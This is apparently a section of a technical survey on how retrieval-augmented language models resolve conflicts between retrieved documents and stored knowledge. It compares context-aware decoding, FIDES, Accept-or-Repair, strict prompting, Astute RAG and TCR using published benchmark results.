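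Weighing evidence can also hurt when the model knows little. On questions about housing law, Qwen3.5-35B's stored answers were wrong 60% of the time. Pham Van and Tran's system scored 2.0 percentage points on these questions, measured as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, compared with 11.4 for simply reading the document.

Weighing retrieved text against the model's own knowledge is most justified for stable, well-known facts. A citation lets readers trace the glue recipe but doesn't make it safer to eat, and the model had enough general knowledge to reject it. Lai and Huang's results suggest that a change of prompt can be enough to provide this protection. When GPT-5.1 was told to check the passage and give it priority, it lost 552 answers that it had right under the basic prompt. Telling it to put its own knowledge first restored 546 of them.

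In the four cases, neither position is better for every question. A sensible default is to defer to the documents on facts that may have changed, and to weigh the documents against stored knowledge on facts that can't change. When it is unclear whether a fact could have changed, the system can give both answers with their sources and dates.

Lai and Huang's questions are about specific past events, so their answers mostly stay the same. But the instruction that improved GPT-5.1's answers would backfire on the question about the prime minister's wife, because it would tell a model whose training data ended in June 2026 that the July article is probably wrong.

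## Context-aware decoding: changing how much the evidence counts

A model may keep its old answer even when a document should override its stored knowledge. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) describe an early LLaMA model that read a passage listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered that the country had won two. Their remedy, context-aware decoding, changes how the software picks each token without changing the model's weights.

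### Amplifying the difference the passage makes

For every token of the answer, the software runs the frozen model twice, once with the passage in the prompt and once with only the question. Both runs also include the answer written so far. Each run gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, and the software combines the two:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with passage − a × score without

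It then converts the adjusted scores to probabilities, with each token's probability proportional to e raised to its score. Setting a to 0 gives ordinary decoding. If the passage doesn't change the scores, the formula returns them unchanged for any value of a.

Suppose a user asks who is married to the British prime minister, and the passage is the July article. The scores below are invented, and each name counts as a single token.

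| Answer | Score with passage | Score without | Adjusted score, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie-France van Heel | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Victoria Starmer | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The passage raises the new answer's score and lowers the old one's, but not enough to put the new answer ahead. If only these two answers are compared, the new one has a probability of about 38% with ordinary decoding and about 88% with the adjusted scores. Its lead over the old answer is −0.5 + 2.5a, so any a above 0.2 would put it ahead.

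The formula favours whatever the passage made more likely, so it would promote a false name from a bad article just as readily as a correct one. It can also penalise a correct answer that was already likely without the passage. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, asked Qwen3-8B how many games in a row the UConn women's basketball team had won. The passage mentioned the team's "two longest winning streaks" and gave the longest as 111 games. The model answered 111 with ordinary decoding and "two" with context-aware decoding. If 111 was already likely without the passage, the subtraction would have penalised it more heavily. Across their tests, the losses on ordinary passages were larger for answers that were likely without the passage.

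### The original results

Shi and colleagues used NQ-Swap, which consists of Longpre and colleagues' passages with names replaced. The replacement name counts as the right answer. The table shows exact-match scores with a = 1.

| Model | NQ-Swap, ordinary decoding | NQ-Swap, context-aware | Original passages, ordinary decoding | Original passages, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 14.7 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 35.5 |
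| LLaMA 30B | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

LLaMA's score on NQ-Swap almost quadrupled. FLAN-T5 gained little there because it already used the passage most of the time, and it lost 3 points on the original passages, a loss Shi and colleagues attribute to its earlier training on Natural Questions. LLaMA and OPT were trained only to continue text, while FLAN-T5 was also trained to follow instructions, as current chatbots are. FLAN-T5's small gain is therefore probably a better guide to what the method would do for chatbots.

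### Following the document more, matching the answer less

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, measured both a benefit and a cost. They compared several decoding methods on NQ-Swap, and their results for Llama 2 13B were:

| Method | Context-following rate (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding with the passage | 69.12 | 33.54 |
| Context-aware decoding | 78.34 | 30.12 |
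| AdaCAD | 80.95 | 37.88 |
| FIDES | 84.82 | 44.52 |

Context-aware decoding raised the context-following rate by 9 points but lowered overall exact match by 3. The paper defines the context-following rate as exact match on questions with a passage, and overall exact match as the same score on all questions, including copies of those questions without a passage. The reported scores don't fit these definitions. Without a passage, the two runs that context-aware decoding compares are identical, so it should leave those answers unchanged, and any gain on the questions with a passage should raise overall exact match. In a smaller test that used only questions with a passage, the two measures should have been equal, but FIDES scored 87.65 on one and 42.88 on the other.

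A likelier explanation is that the first measure accepts any reply that contains the document's answer, while exact match requires the reply to be that answer alone. Context-aware decoding could then put the right name into more replies while also making more of them too long to pass exact match.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, observed this kind of failure with a = 1. Asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama 3 8B correctly began with "Sudan" but then kept copying the passage. The formula amplifies every effect of the passage, including a slight increase in the chance of continuing rather than stopping. In Qwen2.5 7B the effect was the reverse, and "Greenland shark" became "Greenland". Mistral 7B sometimes produced rows of underscores. Of these failures, only the overlong replies would keep the context-following rate high while lowering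 exact match. Yu and colleagues used a stronger setting, a = 1.5, in at least some of their tests, which could make all of these failures more common.

Some models also usually follow the evidence with ordinary decoding, which leaves little to fix. When Jiang and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B correct passages about facts it had wrong, it produced an exact match 86.5% of the time with ordinary decoding and 66.0% with context-aware decoding. When the model knew the fact and the passage was wrong, it gave the right answer only 1.75% of the time with ordinary decoding and 0.5% with context-aware decoding.

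Jiang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Regime Routing, amplifies the passage's effect if the model is more confident in its top token with the passage than without it. Otherwise, it mixes the scores from the two runs, which moves the answer back towards stored knowledge. With Llama 2 13B, this raised the share of right answers when the passage was wrong to 17.0%, and the model still made 84.25% of the corrections.

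### FIDES: a separate weight for every token

In the sentence "The prime minister is married to Marie-France van Heel", only the name is in dispute. Amplifying the passage's effect on "is" or "to" does nothing for accuracy and may damage the sentence. FIDES therefore sets a new value of a for each token, using three signals:

- Opposition measures how much the two runs' probabilities for the next token differ.
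- Shift measures how much their internal representations differ, averaged over the layers.
- Noise measures how much the prediction in the run with the passage changes between the middle layer and the last.

The weight is

a = the larger of 0.1 and 1.5 × (0.5 × Opposition + 0.3 × Shift + 0.2 × Noise)

FIDES requires no training. Yu and colleagues set the three multipliers inside the brackets according to how widely each signal varies on unlabelled examples. With Llama 3 8B, they report an average weight of 0.84 for tokens in the answer and 0.25 for function words such as "the". The 0.84 is higher than their formula allows, because their averages for Opposition and Shift would limit it to 0.77 even if Noise were always at its maximum of 1.

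FIDES is also closer to earlier work than the paper suggests. Yu and colleagues describe AdaCAD, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, as using one weight for a whole response. But *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that AdaCAD adjusts its weight at each token, based on the difference that FIDES calls Opposition. The other two signals, Shift and Noise, are new and seem to have helped. Removing Shift lowered Llama 3 8B's context-following rate from 88.23% to 82.16%, and removing Noise lowered it to 84.82%.

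Running the model twice nearly doubles the time per token. Llama 3 8B took 31 milliseconds per token with ordinary decoding, 60 with context-aware decoding and 65 with FIDES. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't check whether the document is true, so it can reproduce the document's errors. The unexplained figures are a reason to wait for another group to repeat the results.

### Telling the model to use the document

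A plain instruction is much simpler than context-aware decoding. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches, with a = 1 for context-aware decoding, on six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. The ordinary prompt told the model to answer using the passage, while the strict prompt told it to use "only the passage, even if the passage contradicts what you know".

The table shows word overlap with the expected answer for NQ-Swap and accuracy for FaithEval, a multiple-choice test whose passages support false answers. The "ordinary passages" column is the average word overlap on three tests with unaltered text. The last column gives the number of tokens the model processed relative to the ordinary prompt.

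| Method | NQ-Swap | FaithEval | Ordinary passages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 56.9 | 63.6 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Strict instruction | 60.3 | 64.8 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| Context-aware decoding | 62.4 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| Both | 64.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 1.21 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 65.2 | 80.4 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

On NQ-Swap, the strict instruction produced about 60% of the gain that context-aware decoding did, with almost no loss on ordinary passages. It had very little effect on FaithEval. Combining the two methods produced the largest gain on altered passages but also the largest loss on ordinary ones.

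Accept-or-Repair, Lee and colleagues' own method, avoids this damage by leaving most answers alone. The model first answers normally, and the software keeps the answer if its words occur in the passage. If they don't, the software tries context-aware decoding, then a variant that contrasts the normal prompt with an instruction to ignore the passage. It also rejects a new answer that repeats what the model said without the passage, if the passage supports a different one. On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding made 12.2% of previously correct answers wrong, while Accept-or-Repair did so for 4 out of 24,639. Word matching suits short answers but is less suited to long ones, which may paraphrase the passage or combine several parts of it.

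Instructions do not give an operator full control, even over a much larger model. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to ignore its own beliefs and answer from the passage alone. Its accuracy was still about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted those beliefs with an implausible claim than when it agreed with them. One such passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. The passage also affected accuracy when GPT-5.2 was told to use only its stored knowledge. The model scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its beliefs, 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible and 33.7% when it was plausible.

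The models in Jeripity Venkata's test always followed an instruction to answer only from the document, but each document was a single, mostly believable sentence. Sun and colleagues used longer passages, some of them absurd, and had the model write an explanation before choosing among four answers, which gave it more chance to draw on what it had learned in training.

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, on correct and incorrect results from a lookup tool, using three wordings of the instructions. No ranking of the models held across all three wordings, so a prompt that works well with one model needs testing again on another.

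They also trained small sets of added weights to help models choose between the tool and their own knowledge. In the most extreme case, Mistral 7B kept 53.4% of its right answers when the tool was wrong, up from 10.9%. But when its own answer was wrong, it accepted 57.9% of correct tool results, down from 86.0%.

### Comparing both sources before answering

Context-aware decoding assumes that the passage deserves more weight. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, instead have the model write down its stored knowledge and compare it with the retrieved pages. The method trains nothing and works through prompts:

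1. The model writes a short passage from stored knowledge, or none if it has nothing reliable to add.
2. It receives this passage and the retrieved ones, each labelled with its source. It groups those that agree, separates those that conflict and sets aside the irrelevant ones.
3. It proposes an answer for each group, estimates its confidence in each and returns the most reliable one.

In one example, the question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage wrongly named Zachary Levi. Four retrieved passages supported Jason Lee, one supported Levi and five were irrelevant. The model gave Lee 95% confidence and Levi 25%, and correctly answered Lee.

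Wang and colleagues tested Astute RAG on about 1,000 questions from four datasets, with ten passages from Google for each question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 54.5% correctly without retrieval, 55.5% with ordinary retrieval and 61.7% with Astute RAG. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 51.3%, 53.7% and 59.2%. Both models are now several generations old.

Ordinary retrieval added so little partly because it turned right answers wrong nearly as often as it corrected wrong ones. In 19.2% of cases, Claude's answers with and without retrieval conflicted and one of them was right. The answer without retrieval was right in 47.4% of those cases. Always trusting either source would get about half of them right, whereas Astute RAG got about 80%.

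The method depends on how well the model judges its sources. With Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion weights, the method scored 51.3%, almost the same as a simpler system that switches between answering with and without retrieval (51.2%).

Facts that have changed could also cause problems, because the passage the model writes from its stored knowledge can add support for an outdated answer. In the prime minister example, that passage would agree with the June caption, so two sources would support Victoria Starmer and one would support Marie-France van Heel. The source labels might help the model discount its own passage, but Wang and colleagues did not test this case separately.

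*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) introduces Transparent Conflict Resolution (TCR), a system that measures the conflict before the model answers. TCR leaves the main model frozen but trains several parts around it. Two encoders learn from sentences that restate a fact, contradict it or concern something else. One learns to recognise whether two texts are about the same thing, and the other whether they agree on the facts.

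TCR uses them to compare the question with the passage in two ways, and adds an estimate of whether the model can answer from stored knowledge. Two small trained networks convert these three numbers into a form the model can take as input. The system places the converted numbers before the prompt, along with 20 trained "soft" tokens, which are lists of numbers that don't correspond to any words. Neither comparison includes the model's stored answer, which is a weakness because that answer is one side of the conflict.

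On Natural Questions with one web page per question, TCR scored 54.8% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 51.2% for Astute RAG. With Qwen3-8B, the scores were 53.7% and 49.7%. Both models are small, which put Astute RAG at a disadvantage.

The evidence that TCR resists misleading passages is unclear. Ye and colleagues report that it cut the rate at which such passages override correct knowledge by 29.3 points. But in their table, where lower is supposed to be better, the rate for Llama 3 8B on one test rises from 19.5% with a plain prompt to 61.9% with TCR. The column may be mislabelled, since other parts of the paper treat a fall in this measure as a loss. Even then, the change would be 42.4 points, not 29.3.

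### Training and access

| Method | What it trains | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use the document | Nothing | Text |
| Astute RAG | Nothing | Text |
| Context-aware decoding, Accept-or-Repair | Nothing | Token scores |
| FIDES | Nothing | Token scores and internal representations |
| TCR | Two encoders, soft tokens and two small networks | The model's numerical input |

Many commercial interfaces don't provide token scores, so the decoding methods mainly suit open models. An interface that returns only the highest-scoring tokens may not be enough. In the run without the passage, a new name such as van Heel's could be too unlikely to appear on the list, and the software would then have no score to subtract. The operator also has to be able to choose each next token, because every later score depends on it.

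Prompting works with any model, and part of Accept-or-Repair can too. Lee and colleagues tested a version that retries with the strict instruction instead of contrastive decoding. For open questions, this version needs only the model's text output. It gained 4.2 points on NQ-Swap, about half of the full method's 8.3 and only slightly more than the 3.4 from using the strict instruction on every question.
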